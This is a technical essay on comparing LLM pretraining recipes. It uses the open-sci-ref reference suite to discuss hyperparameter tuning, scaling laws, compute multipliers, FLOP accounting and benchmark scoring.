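The suite is meant to compare datasets, so it varies the dataset more than anything else. Four of the nine datasets are filtered web text: Nemotron-CC-HQ, DCLM-baseline, FineWeb-Edu and the English part of HPLT 2.0. Nemotron-CC-HQ also contains a large share of synthetic text, much of it rephrased into something like instructions. The Pile and SlimPajama are older mixtures of several sources. MixtureVitae, Comma-0.1 and the English part of CommonCorpus draw mainly on text whose licences permit reuse. The recipe was tuned on C4, which is not one of the nine.

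Nezhurina's group tokenized all of this text with the GPT-NeoX-20B tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. Because the models in the suite all use the same tokenizer, their losses on the same text are comparable.

The three token budgets are 50 billion, 300 billion and 1 trillion, but not every dataset has runs at every budget. According to LAION's *Open-sci-ref 0.01 release*, the first version had 300-billion-token runs for every dataset, trillion-token runs for only three (DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC-HQ), and 50-billion-token runs for only C4. Version 0.02 reports no final result for the 0.4B model on CommonCorpus. Someone bringing a new dataset should therefore train on 300 billion tokens first, since that budget has the most runs to compare against. A small dataset may have to be repeated to reach the larger budgets. A trillion-token run would go through the Pile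 three times, so its results would partly reflect the effects of repetition.

Every model size is trained on the same number of tokens, as in Pythia, so the small models are heavily overtrained. Nezhurina's group warn that their runs may be far from the compute-optimal ratio, so a line drawn through the four sizes shows only a rough trend and can't replace a fitted scaling law.

### Tuning the recipe

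Nezhurina's group tuned the recipe on 1.3B-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens of C4 or FineWeb-Edu, and chose the settings that gave the lowest validation loss. Models of this size are large enough to resemble the biggest one in the suite but small enough to train repeatedly, at about 830 GPU-hours a run.

They began with a cosine schedule like the OLMo ladder's. They adjusted the settings until their models matched the Hugging Face ones, which showed that the training code was sound. Then they switched to a schedule called warmup-stable-decay (WSD). Here the learning rate rises, stays constant for most of the run, and falls in a straight line to zero over the last 20%, a phase called the cooldown. They tuned this schedule until it matched or beat the cosine results at both 50 billion and 300 billion tokens. These are the configurations they published:

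| Schedule | Token budget | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Peak learning rate | Warm-up steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 50B | 2.65M | 18,839 | 0.003 | 6,000 |
| Cosine | 50B | 4.03M | 12,406 | 0.006 | 1,000 |
| Cosine | 300B | 2.09M | 143,052 | 0.003 | 5,000 |
| WSD | 50B | 2.65M | 18,839 | 0.002 | 6,000 |
| WSD | 50B | 4.12M | 11,921 | 0.004 | 1,000 |
| WSD | 300B | 2.09M | 143,052 | 0.001 | 5,000 |
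| WSD | 300B | 4.12M | 72,661 | 0.004 | 25,000 |
| WSD | 1T | 4.12M | 242,204 | 0.004 | 25,000 |

The suite's longer runs use the last two rows. They warm up for 25,000 steps, which at 4.12 million tokens a step is 103 billion tokens, or about a third of the 300-billion-token run. The cooldown begins at 240 billion tokens, so the learning rate is at its peak for less than half of that run. Nezhurina's group report that the long warm-up improved results at budgets of 300 billion tokens and above.

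WSD needs a lower peak learning rate than cosine. Nezhurina and colleagues put the ratio at roughly two-thirds, which matches the 50-billion-token rows. WSD's peak is lower partly because a cosine schedule averages about half its peak over a run, while WSD averages closer to nine-tenths when the warm-up is short. But in the 300-billion-token rows with the smaller batch the ratio is one-third, so anyone switching schedules at a new budget should tune again instead of multiplying by two-thirds.

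The main advantage of WSD is that a run can continue past its planned end. Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate at every step depends on the run's planned length. A run planned for 300 billion tokens lowers its learning rate long before the end, so extending it to a trillion means raising the rate again or starting over. Under WSD, the 300-billion and trillion-token runs have identical settings until the shorter one starts its cooldown, so researchers can save a checkpoint at 240 billion tokens, cool down one copy and let the other continue. For the 1.7B model, that would take about 20,300 GPU-hours, against 24,900 for two separate runs.

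Users of the suite can do the same. If someone has trained a new method on 150 billion tokens and there is no baseline at that budget, they can take the suite's checkpoint at 120 billion tokens and cool it down over another 30 billion. This produces a matching baseline with a fifth of the compute of a new run. It may differ a little from a model planned for 150 billion tokens from the start, which would probably have had a shorter warm-up.

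### Are fixed settings neutral?

After tuning, Nezhurina's group applied the recipe to every dataset without further adjustment. In the 0.02 release, they concede that this may favour some datasets: "Holding a component fixed does not make it neutral." The recipe was tuned on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and the tokenizer also matters because 300 billion tokens contain less text of the kinds it splits more finely. How the training program samples documents and packs them into sequences may also interact with a dataset's mix and its repetitions.

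They answer that separate tuning would mix the effects of data quality and search effort, and would make the models less useful as common reference points.

Researchers can make the effort equal by running the same search for every dataset, so the first half of this answer is weaker than it looks. Training the 0.4B model on 50 billion tokens at five learning rates for each of nine datasets would take about 14,000 GPU-hours, roughly 12% of the compute needed to train all four model sizes on 300 billion tokens from each dataset. The second half is stronger. If every baseline had its own settings, newcomers would have to repeat the whole search on their own dataset before a comparison was fair, and many of the suite's intended users would not have enough compute to do so.

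How much the choice matters depends on whether the best settings differ between datasets, and the limited evidence suggests that they differ little for ordinary web text. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports formulas for the best learning rate and batch size that hold across different data recipes. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tuned only on RefinedWeb, a filtered web crawl, and used the same settings on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. The two datasets gave nearly the same scaling law. Neither result shows that settings carry over to a dataset full of synthetic text, such as Nemotron-CC-HQ, or to one made of old books and public records.

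Only one of the nine datasets, FineWeb-Edu, was used for tuning, so any resulting bias should favor it. Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM scored higher than FineWeb-Edu at 1.7B without that advantage, so the possible bias casts little doubt on their lead. MixtureVitae and HPLT 2.0 finished about 0.01 behind FineWeb-Edu on the 11-task average, a gap small enough that a little tuning could plausibly reverse it.

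Tokenizers are harder to compare than learning rates, because testing another one means processing all the data again and retraining, and the new losses would not be comparable with the old. The shared tokenizer limits the suite for users whose datasets are in code or in languages other than English.

### One learning rate for every model size

Nezhurina's group defend using the same settings for every dataset, but they also use the same settings for every model size, which is a separate weakness. They describe the learning rate and warm-up as depending on the token budget, but the peak learning rate is 0.004 in every row with the 4.12-million-token batch. The 0.13B model therefore trains with the same peak learning rate and batch size as a model 13 times larger. Both settings came from experiments at 1.3B.

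*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models of 14 sizes, from 4M to 1B parameters, and set the learning rate and batch size for each one using the rules of OLMo's model ladder, because a badly chosen setting at one size could be mistaken for a real difference in performance. The peak learning rate falls from 0.014 for the smallest model to 0.0021 for the largest, roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of model size. The batch grows from about 65,000 tokens to 1.4 million. Applying the cube-root rule to open-sci-ref, starting from 0.004 at 1.3B, gives about 0.0086 for the 0.13B model, twice the value it had. This is only a rough guide, since the OLMo rules also change the batch size, while open-sci-ref keeps it constant.

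Porian and colleagues show what can go wrong when small models get settings meant for large ones. They investigated why Kaplan's group and Hoffmann's group gave such different advice about splitting compute between model size and training tokens. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5M to 901M parameters, in more than 900 runs. For each compute budget they found the size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law for how the best size grows with the budget. An exponent of 0.5 means that size and tokens should grow equally, as Hoffmann's group advised. Kaplan's group had found 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size.

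Porian's group first imitated Kaplan's procedure and then corrected it one step at a time. These are the results on RefinedWeb:

| Procedure | Fitted power | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's procedure | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Fit a cosine decay to each budget | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
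| Set learning rate, batch size and β₂ by model size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The first correction is to count the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for each vocabulary entry. Leaving it out understated the size of the smallest models by about 90% but that of the largest by only about 10%. The next correction concerns warm-up. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, and some small models would have reached their best stopping point before it ended. They had to train past that point to finish warm-up, so small models seemed to need a great many tokens.

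Hoffmann's group had attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Porian's group found that matching the decay to each budget lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Decay lowers the loss, more so at larger budgets, but it has little effect on the best split between model size and training tokens.

In the last step, Porian's group ran 642 small training runs and fitted the best learning rate and batch size as functions of model size. They also raised the AdamW optimizer's β₂ for small batches. AdamW scales each update by a running average of squared gradients, and β₂ controls how far back that average reaches. Small batches give noisy gradients, so the average needs to cover more steps. With these changes, the power was 0.50, matching Hoffmann's result.

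A fixed warm-up and a fixed batch size, both reasonable for large models, changed the conclusion of a scaling study, mainly by raising the loss of the small models. At the lowest compute budgets, shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each reduced the loss by up to 0.5, a very large improvement, while at the highest budgets they made hardly any difference.

The open-sci-ref models are probably at less risk than that comparison suggests. With Kaplan's batch size, the small models had trained for only a few hundred steps at their best stopping point, whereas every WSD configuration in open-sci-ref trains for at least 11,900. Even the smallest 300-billion-token run uses about 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, nearly three times as much as the largest run in Porian's study. Porian's group also suspect that small models are less sensitive to the learning rate when they train on as many tokens as large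 ones, because they then converge fully under a wide range of settings. The 0.13B model trains on as many tokens as the larger ones, or 2,300 per parameter.

For these reasons the error is probably small, but only a direct test could measure it. Testing four other learning rates for the 0.13B model at 50 billion tokens would take about 630 GPU-hours, less than one of the 1.3B tuning runs. Deriving the rules also takes little compute. Porian's whole sweep used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly half of what a single 1.3B tuning run uses, and in hindsight a fourteenth of the sweep's compute could have produced similar settings. Transfer rules such as Complete(d)P aim to reduce the need for sweeps further by carrying settings from a small model to larger ones.

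Until someone runs that test, the 0.13B baseline is probably safe for ranking datasets, because the models compared at that size share the same error. It is riskier for testing a new optimizer or architecture. Researchers will naturally tune their own method at the size they are using, so if it beats the baseline, the gain may come from a better learning rate. The trend across sizes is also suspect, because a poorly tuned smallest model would make it look steeper than it is.

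### What a suite costs

Nezhurina's group trained on publicly funded European supercomputers. Measured throughput on one of them, Leonardo in Italy, gives the following costs in GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips for one dataset:

| Model | 50B tokens | 300B tokens | 1T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | 158 | 950 | 3,167 |
| 0.4B | 312 | 1,871 | 6,235 |
| 1.3B | 827 | 4,959 | 16,530 |
| 1.7B | 958 | 5,749 | 19,164 |
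| All four | 2,255 | 13,529 | 45,096 |

Adding one dataset to the suite, with all four model sizes trained on 300 billion tokens, therefore takes about 13,500 GPU-hours, and all nine datasets take about 122,000. A single 1.7B run on a trillion tokens takes about 19,200, more than all four sizes on 300 billion. The 1.7B runs took about half as many GPU-hours on newer H100 chips. Training the 1.7B model on 300 billion tokens took only 23 hours on 252 A100s.

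Small models take more compute to train than their size suggests. The 0.13B model has a thirteenth of the parameters of the 1.7B model but needs a sixth of the GPU-hours, because it spends a larger share of its work on attention and uses the chips less efficiently. Training the 1.7B model on sequences of 16,384 tokens increases compute by 44% with no gain on the benchmarks, which is a good reason to keep the reference runs at 4,096.

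The two largest models account for 79% of the cost at 300 billion tokens. A group with a smaller budget could drop the 1.3B model, saving 37%, and still cover the full range of sizes. Running only the 0.13B and 0.4B models would use about 2,800 GPU-hours, but a ranking from small models alone can be misleading, as it was for MixtureVitae.

These figures do not include repeated runs. Nezhurina's group acknowledge that their checks on the rankings do not measure variation between seeds. Two more seeds at every size would add about 27,000 GPU-hours per dataset. Magnusson and colleagues included repeated seeds in their experiments, which covered 25 datasets and 14 sizes and took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours. They saved some compute by running the second and third seeds to completion only at 1B, the size whose results the smaller models were supposed to predict.

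### What to release, and what changed in version 0.02

The final weights let others score the models on benchmarks that did not exist when the suite was built. Intermediate checkpoints let them compare models at budgets between the planned ones, or branch off a new run. Logs let them compare loss curves early and stop a faulty run before it has used much compute. Repeating a run requires the training code and configuration, including the exact version of the training software, and the version of each dataset. Nezhurina and colleagues, for example, give the software's code hash and name dataset versions such as FineWeb-Edu v1.0.0. It also helps to have the order of the batches, which Pythia's developers provided.

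The open-sci-ref architecture is not a standard Llama, so the release has to include code that lets common tools load the models. The release also needs a licence, and LAION put everything in the first version under Apache 2.0. Each model's name gives its version, size, dataset, token budget and sequence length, so users can tell which run they have downloaded without opening its configuration.

In the first version, released in August 2025, Nezhurina and colleagues listed three next steps: datasets with permissive licences, mixture-of-experts models (in which only part of the network processes each token) and full scaling laws. Version 0.02 takes the first of these by adding MixtureVitae and Comma-0.1. It also replaces the multilingual CommonCorpus with its English part, drops C4, checks whether the ranking of datasets depends on model size or any one benchmark, and explains more carefully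 what a comparison under a shared recipe can establish.

Some details changed with less notice between versions 0.01 and 0.02. The notes for 0.01 list a dropout of 0.1 for the released models, and those for 0.02 list 0. The test of sequence lengths is described as using a trillion tokens in the earlier version and 100 billion in the later one. One row of the cost tables moved from the 1.7B model to the 1.3B. None of this is likely to change a conclusion, but anyone trying to reproduce a run has to know which notes apply to it. Nezhurina and colleagues keep the 0.01 models online in one collection per dataset and the 0.02 models in a separate collection, so both versions can still be checked.

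## Placing runs on a common compute axis and stating the gain

Researchers can compare runs of different sizes and lengths by plotting them on one chart, with training compute on the horizontal axis and score or loss on the vertical axis. The compute axis is usually logarithmic, so each tenfold increase takes up the same width. Runs that share a recipe form a curve. The vertical distance between a baseline's curve and a new recipe's points is the difference in score or loss at equal compute. The horizontal distance gives the compute multiplier, which is how many times as much training compute the baseline needs to match the new recipe's result.

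### Two numbers from open-sci-ref

The 1.7B models that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on their three strongest datasets are enough to work out both numbers. The scores are averages over the suite's 11 benchmarks, so they depend on which benchmarks are included.

| Dataset | 300B tokens (3.06 × 10²¹ FLOPs) | 1T tokens (1.02 × 10²² FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| DCLM | 0.59 | 0.64 |
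| FineWeb-Edu | 0.57 | 0.60 |

At equal compute, Nemotron-CC-HQ leads DCLM by 0.05 on the shorter runs and by 0.03 on the longer ones. With DCLM as the baseline, the multiplier is 10.2 / 3.06, or about 3.3, because DCLM needs a trillion tokens to reach the 0.64 that Nemotron-CC-HQ reaches with 300 billion.

Those two scores happen to match, but usually the researcher has to interpolate. FineWeb-Edu scores 0.60 with a trillion tokens, and DCLM passes 0.60 somewhere between its two runs. A straight line between those runs on the logarithmic axis crosses 0.60 a fifth of the way along, at 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so DCLM's multiplier over FineWeb-Edu is about 2.6. For Nemotron-CC-HQ, the runs show only that the multiplier over FineWeb-Edu is above 3.3, because FineWeb-Edu never reaches 0.64. Extending FineWeb-Edu's line to 0.64 gives a multiplier of about 17, but reaching that score would take 5 trillion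 tokens, and the dataset holds only 1.4 trillion.

Even the 3.3 is uncertain. The published scores are rounded to two decimal places, and rounding alone would allow anything from about 2.6 to 4.5. Noise between seeds would widen that range. The figure also comes from one model size, and it differs by task. With a trillion tokens, DCLM scores 0.09 higher than Nemotron-CC-HQ on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, but 0.12 lower on MMLU.

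DCLM also used its extra compute inefficiently, taking an already heavily overtrained model from about 180 tokens per parameter to 590. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could train a model of about 9B parameters. A developer with 3.3 times the compute would probably enlarge the model as well and might close the same gap with a smaller increase in compute.

### Why a small gap can be a large multiplier

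The steepness of the baseline's curve determines how much compute a given gap is worth. Held, Hall and Stanford colleagues worked with a convenient formula for this. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, assume that error falls as a power of compute, E = αF^−β, and fit the ratio of the new recipe's error to the baseline's:

G(F) = γF^Δβ

Here γ is the ratio of the two α values, and Δβ is the baseline's β minus the new recipe's. If Δβ is negative, the new recipe improves faster than the baseline as compute grows. Held's group interprets the sign of Δβ only when it is significant in a bootstrap test, which refits the curve to resampled data. When they applied the method to optimizers, the one with the largest early lead over AdamW lost much of it as compute grew.

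Under the same assumption, the compute multiplier is G^(−1/β), where β is the exponent of the baseline's loss curve. One of their curves, for models trained on Nemotron-CC and tested on MMLU's science and mathematics questions, falls from a loss of 2.45 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 1.56 at 10²⁰, so β is about 0.1. On that curve, a recipe with 5% lower loss has a multiplier of 1.7. If β were 0.05, the multiplier would be 2.8. Loss curves flatten as they approach the lowest achievable loss, so multipliers tend to grow at large scale even when the gap in loss does not.

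### Published models on the same axis

Published models can go on the chart too, though they differ from the suite in many ways at once. Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B trained on 11 trillion tokens, using 1.12 × 10²³ FLOPs, and averages 0.66 on the 11 tasks. The open-sci-ref model trained on a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC-HQ averages 0.67 with about an eleventh of the compute.

This is a good reason not to choose SmolLM2 as a baseline merely because it has the same number of parameters. It does not mean that ten-elevenths of SmolLM2's compute was wasted. At about 6,500 tokens per parameter, extra tokens bring very little improvement, and the 11 tasks do not measure mathematics, code or long documents. With only a single published model, there is also no curve to show how much earlier in training it would have reached 0.66.

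EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model for European languages, used 4.08 × 10²² FLOPs and averages 0.52. The suite's FineWeb-Edu model scores 0.57 with 300 billion tokens, a thirteenth of that compute. Because the benchmarks are in English, EuroLLM's multilingual training is the obvious explanation for the gap, but it may not be the only one. Nezhurina's group also tested their Nemotron-CC-HQ model on professional translations of MMLU, where it was competitive with EuroLLM-1.7B and beat it in several languages. They treat that test as exploratory.

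Suppose families A and B each contain a small and a large model, and B's makers trained their small model with a badly chosen learning rate. B's small model would then be weak, which would make the family's trend too steep.

| Invented family | Small model (3 × 10²¹ FLOPs) | Large model (3 × 10²² FLOPs) | Gain per tenfold compute | Straight line to 3 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
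| B | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| B, small model retrained well | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

B scores below A at both sizes, yet extrapolating its line gives it a lead of 0.05 at the next size. Retraining B's small model removes this predicted lead. B's two points alone are not enough to show the problem with the small model, but it becomes visible when a reference baseline scores 0.57 at 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, because the small model scores far below that baseline.

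### What 6ND leaves out

The position of every point depends on how its compute was estimated, and 6ND omits part of the cost of attention. For each token, a layer compares one query with the keys of s tokens, where s is the sequence length, and then takes a weighted sum of their values. With a model of width h, each of the two steps takes about 2sh operations. Training triples the total, as it does for the rest of the model, so a model with L layers needs another 12Lsh operations per token. Nezhurina's group use 6N alone for their compute axis and add this term when they measure hardware speed. At the suite's usual length of 4,096 tokens, their model dimensions give these figures:

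| Model | 6N (10⁹ operations per token) | Attention term (10⁹) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | 0.78 | 0.55 | 71% |
| 0.4B | 2.4 | 1.1 | 46% |
| 1.3B | 7.9 | 2.4 | 31% |
| 1.7B | 10.3 | 2.4 | 24% |

The correction cancels when two datasets are compared at the same model size and sequence length, so the multiplier of 3.3 is unaffected. It does not cancel in a trend across model sizes. On the same tokens, the 1.7B run uses about 13 times the compute of the 0.13B run by 6ND, but only 9.5 times by the fuller count. The fuller count therefore makes the same rise in score look about 14% steeper on a log compute axis.

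Sequence length matters even more. At 16,384 tokens, the attention term for the 1.7B model is almost as large as 6N, and the fuller count rises by 57%. 6ND gives both runs the same compute, though the run with longer sequences took more GPU-hours. The hours rose less than the operations because the chips ran more efficiently. Comparing a standard transformer with an architecture whose attention uses fewer operations requires the fuller count, because 6ND leaves out the saving.

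Researchers also count the number of parameters, N, differently. Open-sci-ref includes the embedding table, and some other groups leave it out. The table holds about a fifth of the 0.13B model's parameters and 6% of the 1.7B's, so mixing the conventions distorts a curve at the small-model end. 6ND also leaves out the compute used to generate Nemotron-CC's synthetic text, which matters to someone deciding whether to make a similar dataset but not to someone who only downloads it.

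### Operations and hours

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the many expert blocks, so N counts only the active parameters, those that process a given token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that on 5 November Marin, an open model-building project at the lab Open Athena, finished pretraining a model on 18 trillion tokens. The model has 535B parameters, 23B of them active, so the run used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Counting all the parameters would give 23 times as much.

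Saving operations does not save time in the same proportion. Before the 535B run, Marin trained a 129B model with 16B active parameters. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that this model was 6.7 times faster in theory than Delphi, the project's recipe for ordinary dense models, but 3.6 times faster in practice on Google's TPU v4 chips, a little over half the theoretical gain.

Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, explains what reduces such gains. The experts sit on different chips, which have to exchange tokens, pad uneven batches and run less efficient code. For the 535B model, Marin's software reached 21.5% of the hardware's peak arithmetic rate. It also dropped 3.4% of token-to-expert assignments, because each expert could take only a fixed number of tokens.

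A multiplier in FLOPs is the better measure of an idea, since faster software may later recover the time lost to a slow implementation. But a group deciding what to train next month needs the multiplier in hours on its own chips.

### Data against models, 2019 to 2025

Multipliers express different kinds of improvement in the same unit. Patel and Han, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, used them to study how much pretraining progress came from data and how much from models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public dataset, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of the two at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

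All the runs used GPT-2's tokenizer. At each compute budget, Patel and Han varied the model size and used held-out loss to find the best one, so their curves consist of roughly compute-optimal models, unlike open-sci-ref's. Loss could not rank models trained on different data, so they scored the models on ten question-answering benchmarks. To get a multiplier, they took the baseline's score at a given budget, found the smallest compute at which the candidate's curve reached that score, and divided the baseline's budget by that compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a multiplier of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7.

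When Patel and Han changed the recipe and the dataset together, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains gives 44. They also describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a dataset effect explains 88% of the variation in scores at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Both findings can hold, because if scores rise faster per tenfold increase in compute at small budgets than at large ones, gains that add in score will still give a combined compute multiplier smaller than the product of the separate ones. Multipliers from separate experiments therefore shouldn't be multiplied together without a run that combines the changes.

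The results on the model side are less certain. Patel and Han tuned the learning rate at five combinations of model size and token budget and used a formula to extend the results to others. For OLMo 2, they used Ai2's published settings instead. Because of this limited tuning, they expect the true uncertainty to exceed their error bars. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, an earlier EleutherAI model, beat GPT-2's at the smaller budgets but lost to it at 10¹⁹, possibly because of benchmark noise. The GPT-NeoX multiplier is extrapolated.

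Scale is the bigger limitation. At the compute-optimal ratio, 10¹⁹ FLOPs trains a model of about 290M parameters, and a 1.7B open-sci-ref run on 300 billion tokens uses 300 times as much compute. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering matters most to small models, which have little capacity to spare, and that many changes to model design are meant to keep very large runs stable. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the changes its researchers tested gave small gains that did not vary with scale, less than tenfold in total, while a few whose gains grow with compute account for most of the past decade's improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibilities that much of the measured progress is really due to better data and that much of the rest comes from a few scale-dependent changes. The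 ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is good evidence about models of a few hundred million parameters, but the order could well be reversed at the scale of commercial models.

### Magic's fifty-fold saving

The same month, Magic, a startup that builds coding models, reported a far larger multiplier. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), it announced a recipe that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOPs. Magic measured loss in bits per byte on held-out text and fitted a curve of loss against compute to its own runs, the largest of which used 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. For each open model, it then divided the model's training compute by the compute at which the curve reached the same loss.

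| Held-out text | Multiplier over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Multiplier over Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 35 |
| Mathematics papers only | 21 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 | 15 |

Outsiders can check some of these figures. DeepSeek's published weights and token count give 6 × 48.9 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which matches Magic's figure. Interpolating between Magic's published losses on research papers gives a multiplier of about 46, close to the 45 it reports. Magic also had Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, confirm the open models' probabilities on Fireworks' own software.

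The rest is unavailable. The code is private, Magic generated the worked solutions itself with another company's model, and it had not released its own model when it published the results. It gives the total compute of its runs but not their parameter or token counts. The counts matter because DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on about 675 tokens per active parameter, probably far more than would minimize loss for its compute. If Magic trained nearer to the compute-optimal ratio, part of the fifty-fold saving comes from DeepSeek's choice to make a model that is cheap to run, and DeepSeek could have achieved that part without any new technique.

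The multipliers are also sensitive to small errors, because the curves are nearly flat. On private code, Magic's loss falls only from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte when compute grows tenfold. Near the point where its curve meets DeepSeek's loss, a 1% error in either loss would change the multiplier by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. Magic reduced one source of error by removing test documents that overlapped with its training data. It could not do the same for the open models, but any overlap there would favour them.

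Magic chose its data to suit code and AI research, so the multipliers measure its recipe on the kinds of text it was designed for. Even so, the lowest multiplier on the research and reasoning tests, against any of the four open models, is 12. A several-fold compute saving on such text is easier to believe than the specific figure of 50.

### Comparing whole curves

A single multiplier is misleading when two curves cross, because the better recipe then depends on the compute budget. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) found such a crossing between CLIP, which trains a model to match images with their captions, and MaMMUT, which also trains it to write the captions.

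They used 15 model configurations and training lengths from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion image–caption pairs, and tuned the batch size, learning rate and warm-up. From these runs they kept the lowest error at each level of compute C and fitted

L(C) = A(C + B)^−α + E.

As in Hoffmann's formula, E is the lowest loss the formula allows. B allows for very small runs, where models are still close to guessing. Fits were tested by using only the runs below some compute threshold to predict the results of the larger runs.

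CLIP had lower error than MaMMUT at small compute budgets but higher error at large ones. The curves crossed between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs for image classification and retrieval, on three datasets. Below the crossing, MaMMUT's multiplier over CLIP is less than 1, so a researcher with a small budget would have rejected the method that does better at large budgets. When the researchers trained the models further on segmentation, in which a model labels every part of an image, the curves crossed at about 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

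The ordering held up better than the extrapolated scores. For a CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion pairs, the fit predicted 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, and an earlier model trained that way had scored 79.2%. For MaMMUT on the same number of pairs, the fit predicted 82.0%, with a confidence interval of 81.5% to 82.6%, but the finished model scored 80.3%. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repetition, since 12.8 billion pairs meant about nine passes through the dataset. But the CLIP model had repeated its data just as often and fell short by only 0.4 points. MaMMUT still beat CLIP, but by 1.1 points rather than the 2.4 the fits had implied, and it used about 21% more compute.

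The same method showed that SigLIP, a CLIP variant that many researchers consider an improvement, scaled no better than CLIP when both trained on the same data. For CoCa, another variant, the runs were too sparse to show whether its curve would ever cross CLIP's.

Fitting whole curves takes many runs, but a constant learning rate reduces the number. One run per model size can then supply a point at every training length, because the learning rate doesn't depend on when training will end. This cut the compute by 98%. Both CLIP and MaMMUT models were worse than with a full schedule, but their curves still crossed between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs.

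## Scoring the runs and telling a gain from noise

Pretraining recipes are compared by loss or benchmark score, and the choice between them can change which recipe appears to win. Validation loss is usually the better measure when the runs share their training data and tokenizer, and benchmarks are better when the training data differ. Neither can show which recipe is better when the gap between recipes is smaller than the gap between two runs of the same recipe.

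### When to compare by loss

Loss works well for comparing optimizers, learning rates and architectures. It averages over many tokens, so small improvements show up clearly, and it needs no prompt or answer format. It also tracks benchmark accuracy well when the training data stay the same. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17B parameters on one mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted S-shaped curves to predict accuracy on each benchmark from several loss-like measures, and most of the measures accounted for over 95% of the variation in accuracy.

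Loss is a questionable way to compare datasets because a model predicts text best when that text resembles its training data. On held-out C4 text, a model trained on C4 has an advantage over one trained on FineWeb-Edu, even if the FineWeb-Edu model answers science questions better. A broader validation set reduces this advantage. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for example, uses 18,523 validation documents that Ai2 also used to monitor Olmo 3, drawn from C4, books, Reddit, scientific papers, code and other sources. But the choice of how much of each source to include can still change which dataset wins.

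Benchmarks can also reveal weaknesses that the loss on general text might not. Krajewski's group trained a second set of models on C4 alone, and these scored well above chance on eight benchmarks but no better than chance on those for code and mathematics.

If the tokenizers differ, the losses need converting to bits per byte. This measure scores a model and its tokenizer together, because the tokenizer affects both how many tokens a text becomes and how many bits the model spends on each one. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) makes this point to correct the many papers, including Meister's, that describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Someone testing an architecture should keep the tokenizer the same, because the conversion can't show whether the architecture or the tokenizer produced a gain.

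Both measures also give most weight to common strings. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models predict different kinds of text, also averages the likelihood separately for each vocabulary entry, so a rare word counts as much as a common one.

### Correcting for chance

Small models often score barely better than guessing, and the guessing score differs between tasks. It is 50% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, and 20% on CommonSenseQA, which has five. Krajewski's group put tasks on the same scale with the formula

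Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random),

where Q is the accuracy and Q_random is the score from guessing. The open-sci-ref model trained on 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scores 0.77 on PIQA and 0.26 on MMLU. After the correction, these become 0.54 and 0.01, so the MMLU score contains almost no information.

Krajewski's group also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance when fitting their curves, because such scores varied more. The same rule makes sense for comparing recipes, since a task on which both models score near chance adds noise to the average without showing which is better.

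### How settings move a score

Solved examples in the prompt can raise a score by several points. Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge results from the Hugging Face leaderboard, which used 25 examples, and the Llama 2 paper, which used none. Both sources used the cloze format and corrected for length in characters. Llama 2 7B scored 53.1 with examples and 45.9 without, and Llama 2 13B scored 59.4 with and 49.4 without. All four models that appear in both sources scored at least 5 points higher with examples, though the prompts may have differed in other ways. Earlier studies suggest that using more than five examples adds little.

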